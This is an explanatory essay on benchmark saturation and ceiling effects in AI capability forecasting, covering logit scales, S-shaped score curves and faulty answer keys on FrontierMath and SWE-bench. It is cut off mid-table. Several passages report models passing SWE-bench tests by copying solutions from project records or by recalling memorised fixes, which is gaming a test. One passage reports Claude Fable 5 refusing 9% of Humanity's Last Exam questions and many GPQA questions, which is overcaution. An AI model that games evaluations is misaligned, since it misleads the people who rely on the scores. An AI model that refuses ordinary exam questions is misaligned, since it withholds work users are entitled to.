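# Benchmark saturation and ceiling effects in forecasts of AI capability

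## What a benchmark score is and how quickly scores reach their limit

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, on which researchers score AI models. An item might be a mathematics problem with one right answer, a software bug to fix, or a multiple-choice question about chemistry. The score is usually the share of items a model solves, so it lies between 0% and 100%. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and forecasters use them to track how fast AI is improving.

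Forecasters mostly work from a frontier series, which gives the best score that any model has achieved by each date and so can rise or stay flat but never fall. The simplest forecast is direct extrapolation, which extends the series along its past trend without modelling what drives it, such as the computing power behind each model. Forecasts stated as benchmark scores are common. For example, the research institute Epoch AI has projected 2030 scores on its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, as it mentions in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*.

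A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. The resulting loss of information is called the ceiling effect. If half a class gets full marks, for example, the test cannot show who in that half knows more. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes this with a small formal model, in which an item separates models best when its difficulty is close to the ability of the leading ones. Much easier items are no longer informative because every leading model solves them, and much harder items are not informative yet because every model fails them. As models improve, the informative part of a fixed test therefore shrinks towards its hardest items, until no informative items are left. Esposito and Zhang assume this pattern and do not estimate it from scores, but it is hard to see how a fixed test could behave very differently.

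How close a model's score is to the maximum also depends on what counts as a success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) introduces a test of 544 simple prompts in families of four related ones. The top five models solve 96% to 98% of the prompts on a single try. Under a stricter rule that requires consistent success over repeated tries and across a whole family, the same five average 85.8%.

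### Percentages and logits

The closer a score is to the maximum, the larger the share of remaining failures that a one-point gain removes. Going from 50% to 51% removes one failure in fifty, while going from 98% to 99% removes half of them. Statisticians often account for this by using the logit scale. The logit of a score p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), the ratio of successes to failures.

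| Score | Successes to failures | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |

In logits, the steps from 50% to 90% and from 90% to 99% are nearly the same length, though the first covers forty points and the second only nine. The logit scale has no upper or lower limit, and a perfect score has no finite logit.

A straight line on the logit scale becomes a sigmoid, or logistic, curve when converted back into percentages. The curve rises slowly near 0%, is steepest at 50% and flattens as it nears 100%. If a model family starts at 10% and gains 2.2 logits every year, its yearly scores are 10%, 50%, 90% and just under 99%. A straight line drawn through the first two scores would predict the third correctly but would forecast 130% for the fourth.

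### Four histories

The best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose from near zero to near the maximum in fourteen months. Epoch AI published the first three tiers in November 2024 because older mathematics tests no longer separated the leading models, which at first solved under 2% of the new problems. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest of these might remain beyond AI for several years. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, fifty problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spent weeks on a piece of research and reduced it to a question with a checkable answer. The best score at launch was about 5%, and all the models together had solved three problems across all their attempts. Epoch AI warned on its page of samples that some of the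 problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 13%, as reported in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 19% on Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In the first half of 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro raised the record to 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 83.0%, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to OpenAI. The company rounded this to 98% in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, and wrote that the model "saturates" the tier. Epoch AI agreed, because Astra had solved the one problem that no model had solved before, which meant AI had now solved every problem in the set at least once.

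These scores do not all come from the same test. In November 2025 Epoch AI changed the harness (the software and settings used to run a model) to give models ten times as many tokens (the units of text that they read and write) per problem, because they kept running out. In June 2026, after an audit for errors, it corrected twelve of the fifty problems and removed seven, leaving the 43 in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. So the 38% and the 83.0% come from different sets of problems, and the gap between them reflects both better models and a better answer key. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the original set's 48 private problems, with solutions. That does not seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen (55%) than on those it had (25%), though with so few problems Epoch AI does not treat the difference as significant.

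Two of the set's 43 problems are public and normally don't count toward the score, so 97.6% means 40 correct out of the remaining 41. Even a much more capable model could gain only one more problem. Logits are also unstable near the maximum, because going from 39 solved to 40 adds 0.7 while going from 20 to 21 adds 0.1. One lucky or unlucky attempt near the top therefore moves the logit about seven times as far as it would in the middle.

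Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose in much the same way. Each item is a coloured-grid puzzle in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. The best score went from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026, with both scores on the same version of the test.

The leading scores on SWE-bench Verified bunched together before they reached 100%. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems reported in open-source software, and a model solves a problem if its repair passes a set of automatic tests. OpenAI selected the problems from a larger collection in August 2024, with human checkers, and stopped using the benchmark in February 2026. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) summarises OpenAI's two reasons: many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions, and scores increasingly reflected what models had been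 trained on. A forecaster could have mistaken the flattening of scores, which was a property of the test, for a slowdown in AI.

Not every benchmark has reached its limit. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 expert-written questions across many academic subjects, and in September 2026 OpenAI reportedly gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 57.2% on it with tools. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the exam as a legacy evaluation, and the company's index uses a version called HLE-Diamond instead. A series of scores can therefore end well before any model reaches the maximum, because the evaluators switch to another test.

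### How common saturation is

These four histories could be a biased sample, since the tests people write about are often those that reached their limit fastest. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted under human review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) state that leading benchmarks "often saturate within two years of release". Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure saturation by giving each of 60 text-based benchmarks, chiefly from large developers' reports and widely cited papers, a saturation index between 0 and 1.

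The index takes the five best scores on a benchmark and compares the gap between the first and the fifth with the gap that chance alone might produce. For a score s on a test of n items, Akhtar and colleagues take the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) to be √(s(1−s)/√n). They combine the errors of the first and fifth scores into the standard error of their difference, divide the gap by this to get a ratio R, and set the index at exp(−R²). The index is 1 when the gap is zero and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. They call an index of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high.

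If the best model scores 90% on a 400-item test and the fifth best scores 86%, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points, R is 0.39 and the index is 0.86, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated. If the same scores came from 10,000 items, the standard error would fall below 5 points and the index to 0.47, so the benchmark would count as only moderately saturated.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. The RAND claim therefore looks about right, though "often" is a little strong.

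Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically alike and close to the ceiling, and stagnated if they are alike but not close to the ceiling. But their index uses the best observed score as its estimate of the ceiling, so it measures only how close together the top scores are. Five models between 16% and 20% on a 400-item test would get an index of about 0.90, higher than the five between 86% and 90%. Some of the 29 may therefore be tests on which models are stuck for now, and a new kind of model could spread the scores out again.

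The other weakness is that the index uses the square root of n, which treats a 400-item test as if it had 20 items. The study does this so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate. With the usual formula, the first example above would have an index of 0.05 and count as barely saturated. Akhtar and colleagues found that the choice of formula hardly changes the ranking of benchmarks (the rank correlation is 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stay in the same category, so the ranking is fairly trustworthy but the headline number of 29 is not.

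Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the study considered all features jointly, although the raw trend with age is weak and not statistically significant. The link with size is partly arithmetic because the index includes test size, so a longer test always gets a lower value for the same scores. Longer tests still have a real advantage, since they can distinguish models that shorter ones cannot. Tests with open-ended answers did no better than multiple-choice tests. Tests in several languages looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which probably explains the difference.

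Expert-written tests were less saturated than other tests of similar age. One of the study's examples is ARC-AGI, but the 92.5% score on its second version suggests that such tests do not resist saturation for long.

Many benchmark designers keep their items secret so that developers cannot train on them. Akhtar and colleagues tested whether private benchmarks last longer than public ones and found no meaningful difference, and they advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. They call the hypothesis rejected, but I would not, because their sample had 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones, so the comparison could miss a large effect. FrontierMath Tier 4, which is almost wholly private, is at least a clear example of a secret test that still saturated.

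 Secrecy may still keep scores honest while a test lasts, which is a separate benefit.

### Where the series stops

Epoch AI had a harder test ready by the time scores on Tier 4 reached their limit. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, and the other four models solved none.

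In the same season, one model scored 97.6% on the Tier 4 mathematics test and 3% on the Erdős test. A forecaster who had correctly extended the Tier 4 series would have predicted a score close to 100%, but that would have revealed almost nothing about the Erdős score. The Tier 4 score can now rise by at most one problem, however much better the next models are at mathematics. The Erdős series has only just begun, and the two percentages don't show how many points on one test equal one point on the other. The forecaster wants to know about ability, which may keep rising after the benchmark can no longer measure it.

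## Why a bounded score follows an S-shaped curve

A benchmark score can speed up, slow down and stop while the ability behind it rises at a constant pace. Suppose that item difficulty and model ability are measured on the same scale, and that a model solves exactly the items whose difficulty is no greater than its ability. The score is then the share of items the model can solve. The function that gives this share for each level of ability is the cumulative distribution of the difficulties. If ability rises by the same amount every year, a plot of the score over time has the same shape as a plot of that distribution.

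Each year the score rises by the share of items whose difficulties lie between the old ability and the new one. The gain is large where many items have similar difficulty and small where few do. Most tests contain a few very easy items, a few very hard ones and many in between, so scores rise slowly at first, quickly through the middle and slowly again near the top. A test with evenly spaced difficulties would produce a straight line that stopped abruptly at 100%.

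The curve is steeper when the items' difficulties vary less. Suppose the difficulties follow a normal distribution and ability rises one unit a year. If their standard deviation is 0.5, the score goes from 10% to 90% in about 1.3 years. If it is 2, the same rise takes about 5.1 years. A benchmark may therefore saturate quickly because its items are similarly difficult, even if models did not improve unusually fast.

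A model has no sharp boundary between the items it can and cannot solve, and it may solve an item on one try and fail it on the next. Item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' abilities and items' difficulties together, accounts for this by giving each item its own S-shaped curve. *On the Assessment of Benchmark Suites for Algorithm Comparison* (2021) describes the standard version, a logistic curve for the probability of a correct answer. Its difficulty parameter shifts the curve left or right, and its discrimination parameter sets the slope. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) estimates similar properties from AI results without assuming a logistic shape. It places models along an axis, fits a curve to each item's results, and records the point where the item reaches half of its total gain and the width of the range of models over which the middle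 half of the gain occurs.

A benchmark's score is the average of its items' curves, so it rises more gradually than it would if each item switched from wrong to right exactly at its difficulty. If the difficulties are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each item's curve is a cumulative normal with a standard deviation of 1, the score follows a cumulative normal with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Even a hundred equally hard items would give an S-shaped curve instead of a sudden jump.

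Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reach the same shape for whole benchmarks by a shorter route. They suppose that a score rises roughly in proportion to capability, except that a model gets 100% when the benchmark is too easy for it and 0% when it is too hard. They then smooth the two corners into a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability and D the benchmark's difficulty, so a model with C equal to D scores 50%. Ho and colleagues say the slope α controls the spread in difficulty of the benchmark's tasks. But α must also depend on how sharply models go from failing an item to solving it. A low α can therefore mean that the difficulties vary widely or that the same model solves many items only some of the time, and the overall score is not enough to tell which.

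### Plateaus that come from the items

A score can also stall well below 100% and then start rising again, even if ability rises steadily. In the table below, ability rises one unit a year on both tests. Test A's item difficulties are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Test B is the same except that a fifth of its items centre on a difficulty of 4.

| Year | Ability | Score on Test A | Score on Test B |
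|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 15.9% | 12.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 84.1% | 67.3% |
| 3 | 2 | 97.7% | 78.6% |
| 4 | 3 | 99.9% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 4 | 100% | 90.0% |

The score on Test B rises by 27 points in each of the first two years, 11 in the third and 4 in the fourth, when ability is crossing the gap between the two groups of items. It rises by 7 points in the fifth year and would rise by another 7 in the sixth. After the fourth year, a forecaster could easily mistake the slowdown for AI progress stalling at about 80%.

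A forecaster cannot tell from the overall score alone whether the items or the models caused a plateau. One who wrongly assumed that Test B had the same item difficulties as Test A would conclude that ability rose by 0.9 units in the first year and by less than 0.2 in the fourth. Scoring the hardest fifth of the items separately from the rest would correct the mistake. Between years 3 and 5, the score on the hardest fifth rises from 2% to 16% to 50%, while the score on the rest barely moves because models have already solved nearly all of them. Forecasters can make this check on benchmarks that report results by difficulty tier, as FrontierMath does.

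Esposito and Zhang argue that item difficulties on structured tests are roughly log-normal, with most items in the lower part of the range and a few far above it. On such a test, steady progress would raise the score quickly at first, then slowly over a long approach to the maximum. The evidence for the log-normal shape comes largely from tests of people, though. Esposito and Zhang's own data, from the recruitment platform micro1, cover what professionals earn for writing and judging hard tasks. These data fit the idea that hard items are expensive to make, but they don't show how the difficulties of AI benchmark items are distributed.

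Their formal model, in which easy items are the first to stop separating the leading AI models, also gives the amount of precision lost as a result. They define the benchmark's validity, B, as the sum of how well each item separates those models, with less weight on items that developers have seen or tuned their models to. The variance of the random noise in a score, measured on the scale of true ability, is proportional to 1/B², so halving B doubles the typical error.

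These effects can be calculated for Test A if an item's contribution to B falls off as a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, as its difficulty moves away from the models' ability. When ability rises from 0 to 2, B drops to 37% of its starting value and the typical error rises to 2.7 times its starting value. At an ability of 3, the error is 9.5 times its starting value. A different curve would change these figures but not the general pattern. When few items lie near the models' ability, the score rises slowly and measures ability poorly, so forecasters have the least reliable data when they are deciding whether progress has slowed.

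### What each curve assumes about the items

Forecasters rarely know how difficult each benchmark item is, so they fit a standard curve to the scores. Each choice of curve requires an assumption about the items' difficulties. The next table shows four curves that all pass through 20% in year 0 and 50% in year 1, assuming that ability rises steadily and the maximum score is 100%.

| Curve | Difficulties it assumes | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
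|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped linear | Evenly spaced, with none beyond a fixed limit | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Cumulative normal | Bell-shaped, with very few extreme items | 80% | 95.4% | 99.4% |
| Logistic | Bell-shaped, with somewhat more extreme items | 80% | 94.1% | 98.5% |
| Gompertz | Lopsided, with a long tail of hard items | 74.2% | 87.9% | 94.6% |

The normal and logistic curves are symmetrical, so the climb from 50% to 80% takes as long as the climb from 20% to 50%. The Gompertz curve is steepest at about 37% and takes longer over its upper half, so it suits anyone who accepts Esposito and Zhang's long tail. The clipped-linear curve does not slow down as it nears the ceiling. By year 4 the four forecasts imply between 0 and about 5 failures on a 100-item test. That difference is small in points, but the forecasts give quite different dates for when models will have solved nearly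 every item.

For some tests, the curve also needs a floor above zero. Ho and colleagues note that random guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions scores about 25%. With that floor, the curve's midpoint is 62.5%, so a forecaster who treats 50% as the midpoint will misjudge how much of the rise remains.

Past scores are rarely enough to tell which curve is right. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted logistic curves, Gompertz curves and straight lines to the frontier series of five benchmarks and compared them by AIC, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters (lower is better). On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the AIC was 25.9 for the logistic, 26.1 for the Gompertz and 27.0 for the line. Differences this small are almost no evidence that one is better than another.

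The fit scores of the logistic and the Gompertz, where lower is better, differed by at most 1.3 on each of the five benchmarks. The straight line fit clearly worse than the logistic on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (29.6 against 16.7), and clearly better on the competition-mathematics benchmark MATH (36.0 against 43.5). Each series has only seven to ten points, while the S-shaped curves have four parameters to fit. The usual correction for very short series would penalise those curves much more heavily and favour the line on MMLU, even though that line must eventually pass 100%. A good fit over the observed years is therefore weak evidence for any of these shapes. One of Krakauer's Gompertz fits has an impossible maximum of 104%.

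The choice of curve matters less over short periods, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough stretch. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), a scheme for rating benchmarks, fits a straight line to past scores to project a benchmark's mean score 30 days ahead, and caps the result at the maximum. If the mean is 70% and rises by 0.2 points a day, for example, the projection is 76%. The projection makes up only 20% of the index's rating of how well a benchmark resists saturation, because even short-term projections are uncertain.

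### Fitting a straight line to logits

Forecasters often fit a straight line to the logits of benchmark scores, which assumes that scores follow a logistic curve from 0% to 100%. If question difficulties are normally distributed instead, as on Test A, the logits rise by 1.7 in each of the first two years, then by 2.1 and 2.8. Progress would seem to accelerate, although ability rises by exactly one unit every year.

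The conversion also magnifies chance variation near the maximum. A score p on n items has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). A small change in p changes the logit by 1/(p(1−p)) times as much, and multiplying the two gives the standard error of the logit:

standard error of logit ≈ 1 / √(n·p·(1−p))

With 100 items, the standard error in logits is 0.20 at a score of 50% and 0.71 at 98%. For models that gain one logit a year, the first error equals about two and a half months of progress and the second about eight and a half. In percentage points, the standard error instead falls from 5 at a score of 50% to 1.4 at 98%. Quadrupling the number of items only halves the error.

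An ordinary straight-line fit to the logits gives every point equal weight, though a score of 50% carries about 13 times as much information about the logit as a score of 98%. Weighting each point by n·p·(1−p) corrects this. Fitting the logistic curve directly to the numbers of solved and failed items also corrects it, and works for perfect scores too.

Without such a method, a forecaster has to drop a perfect score or adjust it. A common adjustment adds half an item to both successes and failures, which turns 100 out of 100 into a logit of 5.3 and 99 out of 100 into 4.2. One item therefore moves the latest point by about 1.1 logits, and the latest point strongly affects the extrapolated line.

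The formula describes how much a score would vary if the designers drew a new set of similar items. Scores from repeated runs on the same items usually vary less, because a model reliably solves the easiest ones and fails the hardest. Chance matters most on small tests, where Akhtar and colleagues say variance dominates the differences between scores.

A frontier series also favours lucky results, because it includes only the best score. If five equally able models each average 50% on a 100-item test and their errors are independent, the highest of their five scores will average about 56%. The real bias is probably smaller, because all five models answer the same questions and their errors are therefore likely to be correlated.

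### Predicting a curve from task lengths

If forecasters could measure the difficulty of items before models solved them, they could predict the curve without guessing its shape. One possible measure is how long a skilled person takes, or is estimated to take, to complete a task. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports such estimates for that benchmark's 500 software problems. Human annotators estimated that 39% would take under 15 minutes, 52% would take 15 minutes to an hour, 8% would take one to four hours, and only three problems would take longer.

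Suppose a model could solve every problem up to a certain length and none beyond it. Raising that limit from 15 minutes to an hour would lift its score from 39% to 91%. Raising it from one hour to four would lift the score only to about 99%. Both increases are fourfold, so they take equally long if the limit doubles at a constant rate, but the first adds 52 points and the second about 8. The estimates of problem length are rough. Engineers working for METR, a research organisation that measures AI performance on long tasks, took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes to fix four of the "under 15 minutes" problems.

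METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) does the reverse calculation, estimating a model's time horizon from its benchmark score. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model completes with 50% probability. The paper assumes that a model's chance of success falls along a logistic curve as tasks get longer, with the odds of failure multiplied by about 1.8 each time the length doubles. It then finds the horizon at which the average predicted chance of success across the benchmark's tasks matches the model's actual score.

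On METR's tasks, this shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method, which uses results on individual tasks. The errors can be much larger when a model's horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length, and they also grow when the assumed slope is wrong. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the true slope is much steeper than assumed, so the shortcut overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini. On some tests, the time a task takes humans hardly predicts its difficulty for models. METR found that success on video questions depends only weakly on the length of the video, and on GPQA Diamond the best models did about as well on long questions as on short ones.

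A forum analysis applied a similar method to SWE-bench Verified, estimating task lengths from the timestamps on the original code changes. Its author assumed that the lengths are log-normal and that the logarithm of the time horizon rises steadily. Under those assumptions the score should follow a cumulative normal curve, so a forecaster could fit the curve to early scores and check whether later ones fall below it. The author proposed combining several benchmarks in this way to gauge whether AI progress is slowing, but warned that the signal would be weak. One reason is that extra hard items, as on Test B, would look just like a slowdown. Independent estimates of task length reduce this risk, but on SWE-bench Verified the estimates for longer tasks rest on only about 40 problems of more than an hour.

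The same author later used the method on two models from the AI developer Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 93.9%. The method translated these scores into time horizons of 6 hours and 34.4 hours. A cruder calculation gives about 2 hours and 11 hours. It uses METR's slope and the annotators' four categories, represented by lengths of 7.5 minutes, 30 minutes, 2 hours and 8 hours. The horizons from the two calculations differ threefold, but both show five- or sixfold growth. That growth added 13 points near the top of the scale, whereas a fivefold increase from a starting score of 32% would have added about 30.

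The author never published the method in full, because scores on SWE-bench Verified seemed to level off at an unknown point below 100%, and without that point the horizons "could really be anything". Brand and Denain estimate that 5% to 10% of the problems are flawed. If 5% are impossible to solve, Claude Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% means it solved 98.8% of the solvable problems, and the cruder calculation puts its horizon at about 85 hours instead of about 11.

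## The highest score a benchmark really allows

A benchmark's effective ceiling is the highest score a perfect model could get when some answer keys are wrong and some problems are impossible, as 5% are assumed to be in SWE-bench Verified. Lucky guesses raise the lowest score above zero. A forecaster needs to know both limits to judge how far along the benchmark's curve a score is.

One formula corrects for both. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share q of the items and guesses on the rest, and a guess succeeds with probability g. Suppose also that some answer keys are wrong, so a model that knew everything would score only c. The model's expected score p is then q·c + (1−q)·g, which rearranges to:

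q = (p − g) / (c − g)

On a four-option test where 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, random guessing scores 25% on average and a model that gets every question right scores 95%. A model that scores 60% can therefore answer (60 − 25)/(95 − 25), or half, of the questions without guessing.

The formula assumes that models guess at random and that faults are equally common among easy and hard items. Neither assumption is quite true. For example, a model that can rule out two of the four options guesses right half the time, so the formula overstates how many questions it can answer without guessing. Rescaling also magnifies chance variation, so with these limits an error of 1 point in the score becomes an error of 1.4 points.

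Epoch AI rescales benchmark scores before they enter its capability index. It sets the score from random guessing to 0 and, if it knows the benchmark's error rate, sets the highest possible score to 1. A benchmark that nobody has audited therefore keeps a ceiling of 100%. That default looks too high, because audits of FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro each found faults in at least 16% of the items.

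### FrontierMath before and after correction

Estimates of FrontierMath's error rate rose from about 5% to 42% while the problems stayed almost the same. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem. Epoch AI then had a random subsample reviewed again, and about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting. According to a May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review later flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI released the second version and put the share at 42%. It had corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 19 of the 50 in Tier 4.

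Epoch AI's index uses error rates of 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4, so the first version's ceilings were about 57% and 60%. GPT-5.4 Pro's record of 38% on Tier 4 was therefore about 63% of the maximum possible score. By then, models had solved 20 of the 48 private problems at least once, by Epoch AI's count. Only about 29 of the 48 were sound, so perhaps nine sound problems were left, while a forecaster unaware of the errors would have thought more than half the test was still unsolved.

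Some faults were found earlier. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grading software had rejected correct answers to one Tier 4 problem, and it raised the scores of five model versions. One problem out of 48 is worth about two points. Epoch AI had also worded a public problem wrongly, and several models had correctly answered it as written.

Two systems have scores on both versions of Tier 4, which allows a rough test of the rescaling formula. The figures in the table come from Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), which took some of them from a secondary leaderboard.

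| System | First version | First version, rescaled to a 60% ceiling | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | 59% | 72.5% |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 80% | 75.6% |

The formula underestimates GPT-5.5's score and overestimates the score of Google's system. Both misses could be due to chance, since the rescaled scores have standard errors of about 12 points. Google's system also ran on the first version without the computing limits that applied to other models. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts GPT-5.5 at about 75% on the second version, which makes its miss slightly larger.

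According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), models ranked similarly on the two versions, but all of them scored higher on the corrected one. The correction therefore matters much more for forecasting than for comparing models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, and the formula suggests that it would have scored about 53% on the first version. A forecaster would have placed 88% near the top of the curve and 53% in its steep middle.

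The corrected Tier 4 seems to have a ceiling of 100%. In Epoch AI's run on 29 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got every private problem right.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

Models have no access to the automated tests that grade their fixes. These tests come from the developers' original fix, so they can require details that the problem description leaves out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's earlier model o3 did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged.

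The reviewers found 59.4% of the 138 problems faulty. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required one particular way of writing the repair. In 18.8% they checked for features that weren't in the description, and 5.1% had other faults. One set of tests, for example, requires a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the description, so a working repair that uses another name fails.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, all of which o3 had trouble with. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Few of the 362 unaudited problems can be impossible, since o3 solved them reliably. If all 82 were impossible, the ceiling would be about 84%, and the best score at the time of the audit, 80.9%, would have been 97% of the maximum.

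Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, ten points above that supposed ceiling. It failed only about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 faulty ones. Brand and Denain's earlier estimate for Epoch AI, that 5% to 10% of the problems are flawed, is consistent with that score only near the low end of the range.

A model can pass a faulty test if it saw the benchmark's problems or solutions during training, which is called contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require an `edit_only` parameter that the problem description doesn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which later version of the software had introduced that parameter.

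OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per problem to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. The effective ceiling is therefore higher for models trained on the answers. If newer models were trained on more of them, a forecaster who assumes a fixed ceiling will mistake some of the resulting score gains for gains in ability.

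Scores on FrontierMath show no such effect. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had not seen and 5 of the other 28. GPT-5.4 Pro also did better on the unseen problems.

Tests can also be too lenient. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the software projects reviewed AI-written repairs that had passed the automatic tests, and would have rejected many of them. Rescaling can't remove these undeserved passes, because their number depends on how often each model writes a nearly correct repair.

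Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". It runs only the 484 problems that it could validate on its own systems, so its scores may have a slightly different ceiling from scores on all 500.

### Above the ceiling on SWE-bench Pro

After the first audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of that benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), while software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

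The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, passing the ceiling of about 70% that a 30% fault rate suggests. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* attributes the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and GPT-5.5 58.6%, both below that ceiling. If 30% of the tasks (about 219) were broken, Fable 5 passed at least about 75 of them, because it failed only about 144 tasks in total.

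Memorised solutions are one possible explanation, though OpenAI's February tests found that contamination was much rarer and milder on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified. No model could reproduce a complete repair word for word. But a model can copy an answer it hasn't memorised. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past code changes. Copying could account for some of the 75 passes, but neither finding shows how many.

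Many of the faults also don't prevent a pass. OpenAI's broken tasks include those whose tests check too little and so accept incomplete repairs. The agents put 4.1% of all tasks in this group, and the engineers put 9.4%. Counting these tasks as passable raises the ceiling to between 75% and 77%. Other faults make a pass less likely but still possible, since a model can sometimes guess an unstated function name from the project's naming conventions.

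If a share f of the items is faulty, and a model that solves every sound item passes faulty ones with probability r, the effective ceiling is:

c = 1 − f(1 − r)

If the fault rate f is 30% and r is 34%, the ceiling is 80.3%. A forecaster who subtracts the whole fault rate from 100% assumes that r is zero.

OpenAI may also have set the fault rate too high. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, audited the whole set and found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That would put the ceiling between 76% and 85%, a range that includes Fable 5's score. OpenAI's reviewers asked whether a task was broken, which is a looser test than whether it is unsolvable. Most of the faults are probably real, though, because "not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on any task that the agents had flagged. OpenAI could also have missed some faults, since its reviewers never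 looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter let through.

The lower estimate of unsolvable tasks, together with faults that block only some solutions, is enough to explain the 80.3% score without any cheating. That seems the most likely explanation, although the copying that Artificial Analysis found means the score may still overstate Fable 5's ability.

A model's refusals can also lower its ceiling. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, so it could not have scored above 91%. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions it had refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The right ceiling for a forecast therefore depends on whether the forecaster wants to predict what a model knows or what its users will get from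 it.

### What a wrong ceiling does to a forecast

When there is no guessing, the logit of a rescaled score is ln(p/(c−p)). A forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100% uses ln(p/(1−p)) instead and underestimates the logit by ln((1−p)/(c−p)). The next table shows the size of this error when the true ceiling is 95%.

| Score | Logit with a 100% ceiling | Logit with a 95% ceiling | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
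| 20% | −1.39 | −1.32 | 0.06 |
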